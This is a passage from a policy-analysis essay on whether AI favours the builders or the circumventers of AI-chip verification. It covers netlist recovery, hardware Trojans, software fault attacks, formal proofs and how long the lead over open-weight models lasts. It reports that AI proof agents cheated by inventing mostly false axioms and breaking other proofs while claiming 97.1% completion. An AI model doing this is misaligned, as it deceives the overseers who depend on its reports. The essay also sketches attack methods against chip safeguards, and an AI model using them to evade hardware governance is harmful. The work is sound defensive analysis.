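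AI has made more progress on the next stage. A netlist for even a modest circuit is thousands of unlabelled gates, and an attacker wants to know which of them form, for example, a counter or a licence check. Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu (2026), in *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, had language models turn netlists back into the kind of code that engineers write. Their method succeeded at least once on 17 of 21 combinations of model and circuit, while giving a model the whole netlist at once worked on only six. A proof tool checked that the recovered code behaved exactly like the original circuit, so any wrong answer would be caught. With the cheapest model, the median cost was under a dollar.

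The largest circuit that the final version of the system recovered had 4,909 gates, though an earlier version handled a simplified Intel 80386 processor with 20,794. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, but a circumventer may not need to understand the whole chip. The security blocks in Petrie's licensing design have fewer than 40,000 transistors each. At four transistors to a simple gate, that is about 10,000 gates, which is between the sizes of those two circuits. Keeping a block small makes it easier for a circumventer to understand as well as easier for the builder to check.

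Efe and colleagues also tested whether designers can hide what a circuit does. Rearranging the circuit without changing its behaviour made little difference, as the AI still succeeded in 35 of 39 runs on disguised versions of three circuits. Locking the circuit with a secret key worked better. An OpenAI model guessed the right key in 69 of 120 attempts on six locked circuits, but an attacker with only the netlist cannot tell which guesses are right. This defence would be weaker in chip verification, because the owner of an AI chip has thousands of working copies and could check a guess against a real chip.

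Reverse engineering is almost entirely a one-time cost, since what the circumventer learns from a few sacrificed chips applies to every copy. The danger depends on what they find. If the design reveals a mistake that software can exploit, the circumventer pays for expensive laboratory work once and can then attack the whole fleet at almost no cost per chip. If it reveals only where to aim a laser, they still have to work on the chips one at a time. A foundry or a thief with the design files can skip the laboratory work and start from the netlist.

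### Shared keys, software faults and robots

A high cost per chip gives no protection when many chips share a secret, because the circumventer needs to attack only one of them and *n* falls from 10,000 to 1. At $20,000 a chip, the attack then costs $10.02 million without AI and $1.02 million with it, so AI saves 90% instead of 4%. AMD's shared signing key in the EntrySign case was a mistake of this type. Designers can avoid it by giving each chip its own key and keeping a register of the keys. The verifier must also check that no key has been used to sign for more work than one chip could do, because otherwise a single stolen key could be used to sign for a whole hidden data centre.

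Software can also sometimes carry out attacks that seemed to need a laboratory. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that extracts a root secret from an AMD server processor using only software. The processor derives its attestation keys from that secret and its firmware version, so anyone who has the secret can sign a report with any version in it. That would defeat the rule of accepting reports only from chips with repaired firmware. Each processor has a different secret, so an attacker has to run the attack on each one, but running a program 10,000 times costs very little.

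Software can also cause some faults without a laser. Researchers have known since 2014 that a program can corrupt neighbouring cells in some memory chips by accessing the same rows very often, an effect called Rowhammer. In 2019 a team showed with an attack called Plundervolt that software could lower the voltage of some Intel processors enough to cause errors in protected calculations. Intel issued an update that blocked access to the voltage control. AI can search for faults like these the way it searches for firmware flaws, because the program that causes a fault can also observe the result. A builder who relies on attacks requiring physical work therefore has to make sure that no software can control the chip's voltage, clock or memory timing precisely enough to cause the faults an attacker needs.

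Robots would reduce *c*. Suppose a circumventer spent $20 million developing an automated line that cut the cost per chip from $20,000 to $5,000. With AI-assisted research, attacking 10,000 chips would cost $1 million for the research, $20 million for the line and $50 million for the chips, or $71 million instead of $201 million. That saves far more than AI saved on the research. The line makes sense only at scale, though, since for 50 chips it would cost many times more than it saved. It would also have to handle fragile, expensive parts in a process that nobody had run before, whereas chip factories automate this kind of handling by repeating the same steps millions of times. A builder planning for the 2030s should still consider the possibility and not treat today's cost per chip as permanent.

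### Chip identities from manufacturing variation

A chip can get its own secret from the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between supposedly identical circuits. A circuit that turns those differences into an identity is called a physical unclonable function, or PUF. In one early type, the verifier sends the chip a string of bits, and the chip's answer depends on which of two signals gets through the circuit first. The designers hoped that nobody could predict the answers without having the chip.

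This proved false for the simplest designs. In 2010 a team led by Ulrich Rührmair showed that a machine-learning model trained on a few thousand questions and answers could predict new answers with about 99% accuracy. The attacker did not have to open the chip. Every chip has a different identity and needs its own model, but collecting the answers and training the model are both automatic, so *c* stays low.

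Designers responded by combining the outputs of several such circuits, and researchers later broke many of those designs too. Other defences have lasted better. Some systems limit the number of queries, so that an attacker never collects enough examples. Many products now use the variation only to regenerate a secret key inside the chip, and the raw responses never leave it. The attacker then has no data to train a model on and has to go back to measuring leaks or opening the package. Better AI alone would not revive the 2010 attack, because the attacker would still lack the data.

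### Planted circuits

A circumventer who can influence the design or the factory can plant a hardware Trojan instead of attacking finished chips. This hidden change might leak a key or make a meter read low, and manufacturing will copy it into every chip at no extra cost. Nobody can remove it later without replacing the chips.

AI makes Trojans easier to write. Over two years, New York University ran a contest in which teams used language models to insert flaws into open-source chip designs and then demonstrate attacks. Some teams automated the whole process. NYU Tandon's *Hammond Pearce*, a page about one of the researchers, reports that two teams of undergraduates with little knowledge of chip design produced flaws of medium to high severity. The contest did not give the students access to a real company's design files, and getting that access may be harder than writing the Trojan.

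Defenders have had some success with the same imaging that reverse engineers use. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues compared electron-microscope images of chips from four manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres) with the design files. They couldn't alter finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files and checked whether their software detected them. It found 37 and missed three, all on the 28-nanometre chip, where a single speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells (the small groups of transistors that perform logical operations), according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells.

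A false-alarm rate of one in 3,000 is good for a test chip, but an AI chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 alarms, too many for people to check. Image-recognition AI should be good at sorting them, and the Bochum team thinks machine learning could probably also find the changes the team missed. The AI would first need adequate images of chips with features much smaller than 28 nanometres.

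The inspector has two advantages over someone who images a chip to attack it. An attacker has to reconstruct an unknown design, while an inspector with the design files only has to look for differences between the chip and the files. The inspector also needs few chips. If a factory has altered a whole production run, one chip is enough to reveal it. If it altered only one chip in ten, a random sample of 30 would include an altered one 96% of the time. Destroying 30 chips at $30,000 each costs $900,000, which a verifier responsible for billions of dollars' worth of hardware could afford.

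However, the inspection would miss the kind of Trojan that the New York students wrote. They changed the design code, so a chip made from it would match its design files. Finding such a Trojan requires examining the code, and AI can help either to hide the Trojan or to find it. In the *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* at the IEEE HOST conference in May 2026, teams that used language models to hide Trojans in small circuits competed against teams that used language models to find them.

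Access to the code is a political question as well as a technical one. A government that receives only finished chips from a rival's manufacturer can't search the design for Trojans or compare the chips with it. It would first have to reconstruct the design from images or persuade the manufacturer to hand over some of its most valuable trade secrets. AI like that of Efe and colleagues could help with the last part of the reconstruction.

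## Can computer-checked proofs put the builder ahead?

Builders and circumventers can both use AI to look for flaws, but some flaws may remain however long a builder looks. Formal verification can rule out whole classes of them. A builder proves mathematically that a program or circuit meets a stated specification, and a computer checks the proof. If the proof shows that a certain kind of mistake is absent, a circumventer can't find one, however much skill or computing power they have.

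Computer-checked proofs are the strongest argument against the view that AI helps both sides equally, because their benefit doesn't depend on how good the circumventer's AI is. Suppose AI made the circumventer a hundred times as productive while the builder had no AI. The circumventer would end the year with about 67 usable flaws from the earlier pool of 100. If the builder had ruled out 95 by proof before release, the circumventer would end up with about three, or none if the proof had covered all 100.

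### A boot routine that runs only signed code

Suppose a boot routine copies the firmware from storage into memory, checks the signature on the copy, and jumps to the copy if the signature is valid. Otherwise it halts.

The specification states what must be true of the routine. Here, whenever the processor jumps to the firmware, the firmware in memory at that moment must carry a valid signature. If *M*(*t*) is the contents of that memory at time *t*, then Valid(*M*(*t*)) must hold at every time *t* when the processor jumps to the firmware.

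The model is a mathematical description of the machine. It covers what each instruction does and what else can change the memory, such as a network card that writes to it directly.

The proof derives the specification from the model and the code. Suppose the signature check succeeds at time 1 and the jump comes at time 2. Because the check succeeded, Valid(*M*(1)) holds. Nothing writes to that memory in between, so *M*(2) = *M*(1). Therefore Valid(*M*(2)) holds.

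A proof checker, such as Lean or Rocq, is a program that confirms each step of a proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Its core is small enough for people to examine closely.

A flaw in the routine shows up as a step that the checker rejects. If the model includes the network card and the routine lets the card write to the memory, *M*(2) might differ from *M*(1), and the proof fails. The builder then has to lock the memory before checking the signature. Ordinary testing could easily miss this flaw, because it would appear only if the card wrote at exactly the wrong moment.

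Mistakes like this are common in real roots of trust. *Mjolnir* (2026) studies 34 known security bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. Fifteen of them involve missing permission checks, faulty authentication, faulty signature checks, or data that can change after it is checked but before it is used.

### From seL4 to Fermat's Last Theorem

The historical benchmark is seL4, a microkernel (the small innermost part of an operating system). In 2009 it became the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof that its code meets its specification, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program and showed that information can't flow between programs that should be isolated. The kernel had roughly 10,000 lines of C, and the original proof took about 20 person-years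 by the developers' count. Few projects could spare that much labor, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software to the need to write proofs by hand.

AI was little help with this work until very recently. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* still used a theorem from seL4 to illustrate why language models struggled with proofs about real software.

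By the autumn, AI agents were producing the largest computer-checked proofs in existence. Anthropic had Claude write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had expected to take years. Dozens of agents finished it in 11 days, writing 13 million lines of Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project, the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record that had to be resolved, so the computer checking was stricter than decades of expert reading.

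These results are only indirect evidence about firmware. In both cases the agents could follow proofs people had already published, and mathematicians agreed on what the theorem said. Someone proving that a new root of trust is secure has no earlier proof to follow and first has to decide what "secure" means.

### Proofs of working code and chips

The closest recent counterpart to seL4 is a proof of xv6, a small operating-system kernel that universities use for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report that they and their AI agents proved its 6,657 lines of code in 102 days, including the time to build the framework. They spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented machines. Even if both researchers worked every day, their effort came to about 0.56 person-years, roughly a thirty-fifth of the figure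 for seL4.

The comparison is rough. The seL4 team had to develop many of its own methods, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich are experts who typed 160,000 words of instructions. They found the agents good at filling in proofs but poor at inventing the abstractions that made those proofs manageable. On the other hand, nobody designed xv6 to be easy to verify, and it runs on several processor cores at once, which makes proofs much harder.

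This proof's most useful feature for chip verification is that it covers the boot code and the exact bytes of the finished program, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6, including one in the boot code, which failed to switch on a setting the kernel needed. The kernel would have failed on hardware that follows the official specification, but the developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator that switches the setting on by default.

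Secure boot also depends on cryptographic code, and AI has made proofs of that code cheap. Three people had spent five months verifying Curve25519-dalek, a library that the Signal messaging app uses. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) used an AI system to produce a new proof in 11.4 hours for $467. The system started with the library's top-level specifications and a set of trusted facts, so the comparison with the human team is somewhat unfair. But it also verified a second library that had no earlier proof.

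*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes work on SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library in Windows. AI agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for 16,680 lines of code, some of it experimental, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of code. Early in the project, the team spent about six months on one part of one algorithm. By September 2026, an agent needed about a week, plus a few days of human review, to specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm.

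Proofs of chip designs are less advanced, but they exist. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (Lee and Kang, 2026) proves that a processor design with any number of cores follows its instruction set, even though each core executes instructions out of order for speed. AI agents wrote most of the proof. The design leaves out caches and several other features of fast commercial processors, so it is far simpler than an H100. But a guarantee processor or a licensing block may be no more complex than this design, since builders can keep them small.

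None of these projects covered the firmware of an AI chip. If the SymCrypt proofs' cost of $5 a line carried over, proving 20,000 lines of root-of-trust firmware would cost $100,000, plus the time people spend writing and reviewing the specification. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be a tiny fraction of the $120 billion needed to replace 4 million H100s.

### Proofs that keep up with updates

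A proof covers one version of a program, and even a small change to the source code can rearrange the bytes of the compiled program. Repairing the proof by hand after every release would be tedious. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof 26 times for new versions of xv6. For the 25 updates they could measure, the median was 35 minutes of agent time. The slowest took about 12 hours, which is short enough for urgent firmware repairs.

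Proofs also make slow updates less dangerous because they stop flaws from entering the firmware. The table uses the earlier example of ten new flaws a year, in which AI that sped up both sides tenfold helped the circumventer once repairs took longer than about 11 weeks. The last column assumes that proofs rule out 90% of new flaws.

| Time for repairs to reach the chips | Usable flaws without AI | With tenfold AI on both sides | With tenfold AI and proofs |
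|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 month | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 months | 2.4 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| 9 months | 6.6 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

The 90% figure is a guess. In Caliptra, 44% of bugs involved faulty permissions, authentication or checks. If proofs ruled out only that share of new flaws, the circumventer would have 4.3 usable flaws at a nine-month delay, which is still fewer than without AI.

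A circumventer can use the same tools to find flaws. When an agent tries and fails to prove unverified firmware correct, it has often found a mistake. In SymCrypt, for example, an agent that got stuck on a proof drafted a bug report and suggested a one-line repair. But if the builder has already proved the firmware correct, a circumventer who repeats the proof learns only that it is right.

### Using AI that nobody trusts

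A builder who accepts a repair from an AI normally has to trust the AI or read its work. A checked proof removes much of that problem, because the checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Even an AI trying to sabotage the chip would have to get a false proof past the checker. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) relies completely on this check. Its AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, and people reviewed only the specifications.

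That leaves much less to read. The proof of xv6 is about 1.6 million lines long, but the statement of its main theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus about 21,000 lines of an existing processor model. For SymCrypt, people had to trust about 2,800 lines of core specification.

People do have to read those lines carefully, because agents cheat. An early version of Sun and colleagues' system reported completing 97.1% of its task. An audit found 11 proofs that relied on axioms (statements accepted without proof) the agent had made up, and all but one of these were false. Five other proofs caused proofs elsewhere in the library to fail. The prompt had forbidden both. Sun and colleagues then wrote automatic checks that reject new axioms, altered specifications and broken proofs. With these checks, the same model found valid proofs of corrected versions of all 11 statements for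 $45.

Anthropic made similar checks on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. It confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a separate program compared the theorem's statement with the one in Lean's main mathematical library. A new boot routine has no standard statement to compare with, so people have to judge its specification themselves.

Under a treaty, each government could run the checker on its own computers without trusting the builder, the builder's AI or the other government. Checking the whole xv6 development takes about 81 minutes on a 24-core machine. Because the proof is about exact bytes, a verifier could also check those bytes against the firmware fingerprint in each chip's attestation. This would shorten certification, one of the steps that AI otherwise does little to speed up. The manufacturer would have to share the firmware, which fits the FlexHEG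 proposal better than it fits today's closed chips. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source, partly because firmware on a proprietary chip would be harder to audit.

### Proving the wrong thing

*Pre-QED* (2026), which is about choosing what to prove, observes that a proof is only as trustworthy as its specification. Even a reasonable specification can fall short. The one for the boot routine above requires a valid signature but not a recent version, so the routine could load an old release with a known hole and still meet the specification. A routine that always halted would also meet it, since it would never run unsigned code. Proving this specification would not have protected Nvidia's mining limiter either, because the driver that unlocked the RTX 3060 carried a genuine signature.

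People can also mistake an empty theorem for a useful one. Kaashoek and Zeldovich thought their agents had proved that xv6's files survive a power cut, but the theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk, so it showed nothing about recovery. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that neither had read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether the project was finished.

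The xv6 theorem does not cover leaks of data from one program to another. That is a more serious omission for a root of trust, which is worthless if its key leaks. Later work on seL4 shows that people can prove secrecy properties, but the builder has to include them from the start.

Proofs therefore end only part of the contest between builder and circumventer. A circumventer will look for harmful behaviour that the specification permits, and AI can help. The builder can also use AI to look for these gaps, for instance by asking several models to propose attacks that would leave the theorem true. The outcome again depends on who searches more thoroughly, although a few thousand lines of specification give the circumventer far less room than a large body of firmware.

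### When the chip differs from the model

A proof also depends on the machine behaving as the model describes. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found an error in the official model of their processor, which let one core restore access to memory that another core had just withdrawn. They also ran 77 tests to compare their model of the whole computer with an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor. The tests revealed 35 discrepancies, many in features that xv6 did not use. They corrected the model, but tests can't show that a model is right in every case.

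Physical attacks fall outside the model that a proof covers. The proof about the boot routine assumes that the processor carries out every instruction correctly, but a well-timed laser pulse might make it skip the signature check. Most models also leave out power use and timing. Ho and colleagues proved that SymCrypt's code gives correct answers, but not that it avoids leaking secrets through side channels, which Microsoft tests for separately. O'Gara and colleagues say that robust protection against tampering, including by states, will be essential. A proof doesn't reduce that need, but it can force a circumventer to work on chips one at a time instead of copying a file.

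Proofs about circuits leave another gap between the design and the silicon. Lee and Kang translated a common source into two versions, one for the proof and one for making circuits, so a translation error could make the two differ. A factory could also add a hidden circuit to a perfectly proved design, so the verifier would still have to inspect sample chips. A proof makes these inspections more useful, because a chip that matches the proved design has the proved properties. Without a proof, a chip may match the design and reproduce its mistakes.

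### Keys and signature schemes fixed in a chip

In the boot routine, Valid(*M*) means that the signature passes a mathematical test. The proof doesn't show that only the manufacturer can produce a passing signature. That claim depends on a mathematical problem being too hard to solve, which cryptographers believe but haven't proved. Anyone who solves it can sign their own firmware, and every chip that uses the signature scheme will accept it. If the chips also use the scheme for attestation, the attacker can forge reports too, without touching a chip.

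The security of RSA, a widely used scheme, depends on the difficulty of factoring. An RSA public key contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can sign as the key's owner. In 2020, researchers factored an 829-bit challenge number, which was then the public record.

With the best known method on ordinary computers, the work of factoring a number *N* grows roughly in proportion to

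exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)).

By this formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 200 times as much work to break as an 829-bit one, and a 2048-bit key more than 200 billion times as much. More computers and better software could make up a factor of 200, and AI can help engineers improve the software. An owner of thousands of AI chips may also have the computing power. A designer should not rely on a 1024-bit key in read-only memory, because a circumventer who factored the number once could sign firmware for every chip with that key. Faster engineering alone won't make 2048-bit keys breakable, though a large quantum computer could break them.

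Designers who worry about quantum computers can use ML-DSA, the main standard for signatures meant to resist them. It relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. AI may find weaknesses in quantum-resistant schemes too. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page that collects AI news, Anthropic said at the end of November 2026 that unreleased Claude models had found theoretical flaws in this kind of cryptography. The new Cryptography Incident Review Group had already discussed the results at an invitation-only meeting at MIT.

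A theoretical flaw may not lead to a practical attack, but other researchers may build on it. Any scheme is riskier in a part of the chip that can't be changed than in firmware the maker can update, because the fixed part has to stay secure for as long as the chip is in use.

Formal verification of an implementation doesn't protect against a break in the underlying cryptographic algorithm. Ho and colleagues have verified an implementation of the ML-DSA signature scheme. If someone broke ML-DSA, the proof would still be correct, but the code would accept forged signatures.

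AIAIAI.FYI also lists, as a rumour, a Washington Post report that technology companies were upgrading their encryption faster after the US National Security Agency warned about an unpublished AI discovery. If the report is right, chip designers can't know whether the discovery weakens a scheme already fixed in chips until the details come out.

A designer can prepare by building two unrelated signature schemes into the chip and requiring firmware to pass both. A large quantum computer would break RSA, so a chip that paired RSA with ML-DSA would then depend on ML-DSA alone. Hash-based signatures are a better partner for ML-DSA because they depend only on hash functions, which condense a file into a short fingerprint, and cryptographers expect them to withstand quantum computers. These signatures are larger than others, and some versions allow only a limited number of signatures per key. Those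 drawbacks matter little for a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year, but more for a chip that signs reports all day.

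## Do both sides have the same AI at the same time?

The builder uses the AI models of one year, but the chip has to withstand those of later years, so a signature scheme that looks safe when the chip leaves the factory may fail against an AI that nobody has built yet. Premise 2 of the symmetry argument, that both sides have equally good AI at the same time, does not account for this. The premise can also be false at any given moment, because either the chip maker or the chips' owner may be using a model that nobody else can get.

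### What the builder can get first

AI developers use their models before anyone else does, and they choose who gets them next. Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Two weeks is too short to help chip designers much, but some restricted releases last longer. In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release, and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. It released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone on 9 June, so the participants had about two months with a tool that outsiders couldn't buy.

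In the earlier pool of 100 flaws, a builder with tenfold help from AI would find about 45 in two months, but Project Glasswing may have helped its participants less than that. Ho (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but concluded that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. Since exploiting flaws mostly helps attackers, keeping the model from attackers may have mattered more than giving it to defenders.

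Developers can also restrict a model after its public release. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. A closed model runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse and ban users. Anyone who asks the model for help defeating verification also leaves a record. The same safeguards can hinder honest builders. A small company designing a verification device might need special permission before a model would help it attack its own prototype.

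Even if both sides use the same model, the builder has an advantage from closed firmware and from private design files, such as circuit code and the results of failed tests. But a treaty may require the builder to give up this advantage, and the kind of open-source guarantee processor Petrie and Aarne want would give circumventers the same files.

### How long the lead lasts

A circumventer who wants to avoid a developer's safeguards can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its developer's control. The gap between these models and the best closed ones roughly measures the builder's lead over a circumventer with no special access.

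Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, checked when a public closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a general index of AI ability. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Three earlier flagship models were between 71 and 130 days behind at release, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. As Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a builder with access to those would have a longer lead.

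The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between two OpenAI models released in March and April 2026, while the best closed models scored 171. Mantell and Stewart advise caution because some scores are based on only a few tests.

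Government testers found a similar gap for the previous version, GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on attacks against simulated networks. Most open-weight models that the institute tested in 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. CAISI, an American government testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 similar to a closed model from February 2026 in cybersecurity and to one from December 2025 overall. That places it closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than in general ability, while Raschka's and Barry's figures together suggest the reverse. A builder can probably count on a lead of three to seven months, but may not know where in that range it falls.

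The table below uses the pool of 100 flaws to illustrate how much such a lead helps. The builder searches alone with tenfold AI during the head start, and then both sides search with it.

| Builder's head start | Flaws left when the circumventer gets the same AI | Highest expected number of usable flaws afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3.0 |
| 3 months | 41 | 1.2 |
| 6.5 months | 14 | 0.4 |

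These figures assume that repairs reach the chips immediately. A head start is most useful before the chips leave the factory. Once they are in data centres, the lead could run out before owners install the repairs, and a published repair helps attackers in the meantime. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox repairs that users had not yet received into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

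Restricting models may be useful even if it can't keep powerful offensive AI from malicious users for more than a year or two, because a builder with an unfinished chip can do a lot in six months. Some commentators doubt that restrictions achieve much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks nobody can now keep such AI from malicious users. Uren reads a June 2026 warning about AI from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission of this.

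Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the lead by limiting their models' dangerous abilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights. By contrast, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop such attacks. AISI warns that people with a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Restoring an ability that the developer has removed may be harder.

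Open-weight models also cost less to use. AISI puts the cost of one long attempt on a simulated network at about $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress, but a circumventer could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with a closed model.

### A smuggler, a company and a rival state

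A smuggler wants to sell restricted chips without the location check revealing where the chips went. The smuggler has no unreleased models, but has hardware that can run open-weight ones, where no developer can see the prompts. The builder's lead over the smuggler is the three to seven months measured above. A chip that is useful for four years is still worth selling after seven months, so the smuggler can wait, and the lead protects the builder only if the builder uses it to finish repairs.

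An ordinary company that owns its chips can use the same open-weight models and may get more help from closed ones. Companies routinely test the security of their own equipment, so an AI developer would find it hard to tell a dishonest request from an honest one. The builder's lead over such a company could be close to zero.

Many proposed rules would mainly check companies that develop frontier AI. For these companies, the lead may be negative, because their unreleased models may be better than anything the builder can use. Outsiders would also struggle to learn how much better. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a high level of access inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative,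 saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

A frontier developer can also run far more copies of a model than the builder can. Suppose it searches ten times as hard as the builder, instead of a tenth as hard as in the earlier example. If AI then multiplies both efforts by ten, the developer finds nearly all 100 flaws, but the builder has repaired 97 of them, so only about three are usable. The extra copies give the developer a limited advantage, because it can use only the flaws the builder has missed. A better model is more dangerous than more copies, because it may find flaws that the builder's AI can't detect. If there were 10 flaws of that type, all 10 would stay usable however long the builder searched.

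A verifier could require frontier developers to give the builder each new model on the day their own staff start using it, but a dishonest developer might hand over a weaker version. Scher and Thiergart suggest using confidential computing to check that the model an evaluator tests is the same one the developer trains or uses. However, this check relies on security features in the developer's own chips, the same features the builder is trying to strengthen.

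When the other side is a rival state, the answer depends on which country is checking which. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the United States wanted to check exported chips, it could therefore run many more copies of its models than China could, and the best closed models are also American. China could close the gap in model quality by stealing a model's weights, and the United States might not notice. Scher and Thiergart include protection against such theft in the work that has to start early.

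The positions could also be reversed. In one of Scher and Thiergart's hypothetical futures, the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and an AI that can do almost any remote job. China threatens war if American AI development continues, and the two agree to let China verify that the development is slow. China would be checking a country that has better AI and uses chips designed by American companies. It would have good reason to prefer methods that don't depend on having the best AI, such as sending inspectors to count chips and install cameras.

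### Four years in service

A lead of a few months can't protect a chip for its whole working life. Suppose a manufacturer fixes the circuits and read-only boot code nine months before the chip goes on sale. If open-weight models are seven months behind, on the first day of sale anyone can download a better model than the manufacturer had when it finalized the design. After that, the models available to attackers keep improving, while the circuits and boot code stay the same.

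METR's time horizon is one measure of how fast models improve. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of them in software, double about every 3.6 months. Over *m* months, a doubling time of *d* multiplies the horizon by

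2^(*m*/*d*).

At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, AI time horizons would double about 13 times if a chip stays in service for four years. The growth over that period depends heavily on the doubling time. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a 2026 study, found slower growth on hacking tasks.

| Trend | Doubling time | Doublings in four years | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
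| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 13.3 | 10,000 times |
| Hacking tasks, models since 2024 | 5.7 months | 8.4 | 340 times |
| Hacking tasks, models since 2019 | 9.8 months | 4.9 | 30 times |

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months for four more years, it would reach about 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work, though no one has tested a model on a task that long.

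The trend seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 10% change would mean 12 to 15 doublings in four years. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. At METR's rate, a factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress.

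It is less certain that such figures carry over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with task lengths reported from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the extrapolation between June and October 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks, unlike most real work, are self-contained and can be scored by a computer. Attacking firmware is closer to METR's tasks than most jobs are, because the attack either works on the chip or doesn't, but hiding an attack for months is no closer to them than most jobs are.

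Even a perfect forecast of task length would not give the chance of a break-in. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

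Searching for flaws also isn't a long task in METR's sense. METR doesn't count looking for needles in an enormous haystack, because many workers can each take a part. Finding a mistake in a large body of firmware is often like that, so the number of copies of the AI a circumventer can afford to run may matter more than its time horizon. A better example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another problem. Turning several small flaws into one working attack is probably more like that.

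Most importantly, an AI can't find a flaw that isn't there. For a given part of the chip,

chance of a break-in = chance that a usable flaw exists × chance that the attacker finds it.

Suppose the boot code has a 20% chance of containing a usable flaw, and today's AI would find it one time in ten. The chance of a break-in is then 2%. If the AI of 2030 always found such flaws, the chance would rise to 20%, a tenfold rise even though the task length had grown 10,000-fold. If the builder had reduced the chance of a flaw to 1% before manufacture, no improvement in AI could raise the chance of a break-in above 1%. This is why the builder should put the most effort into the parts that can never change.

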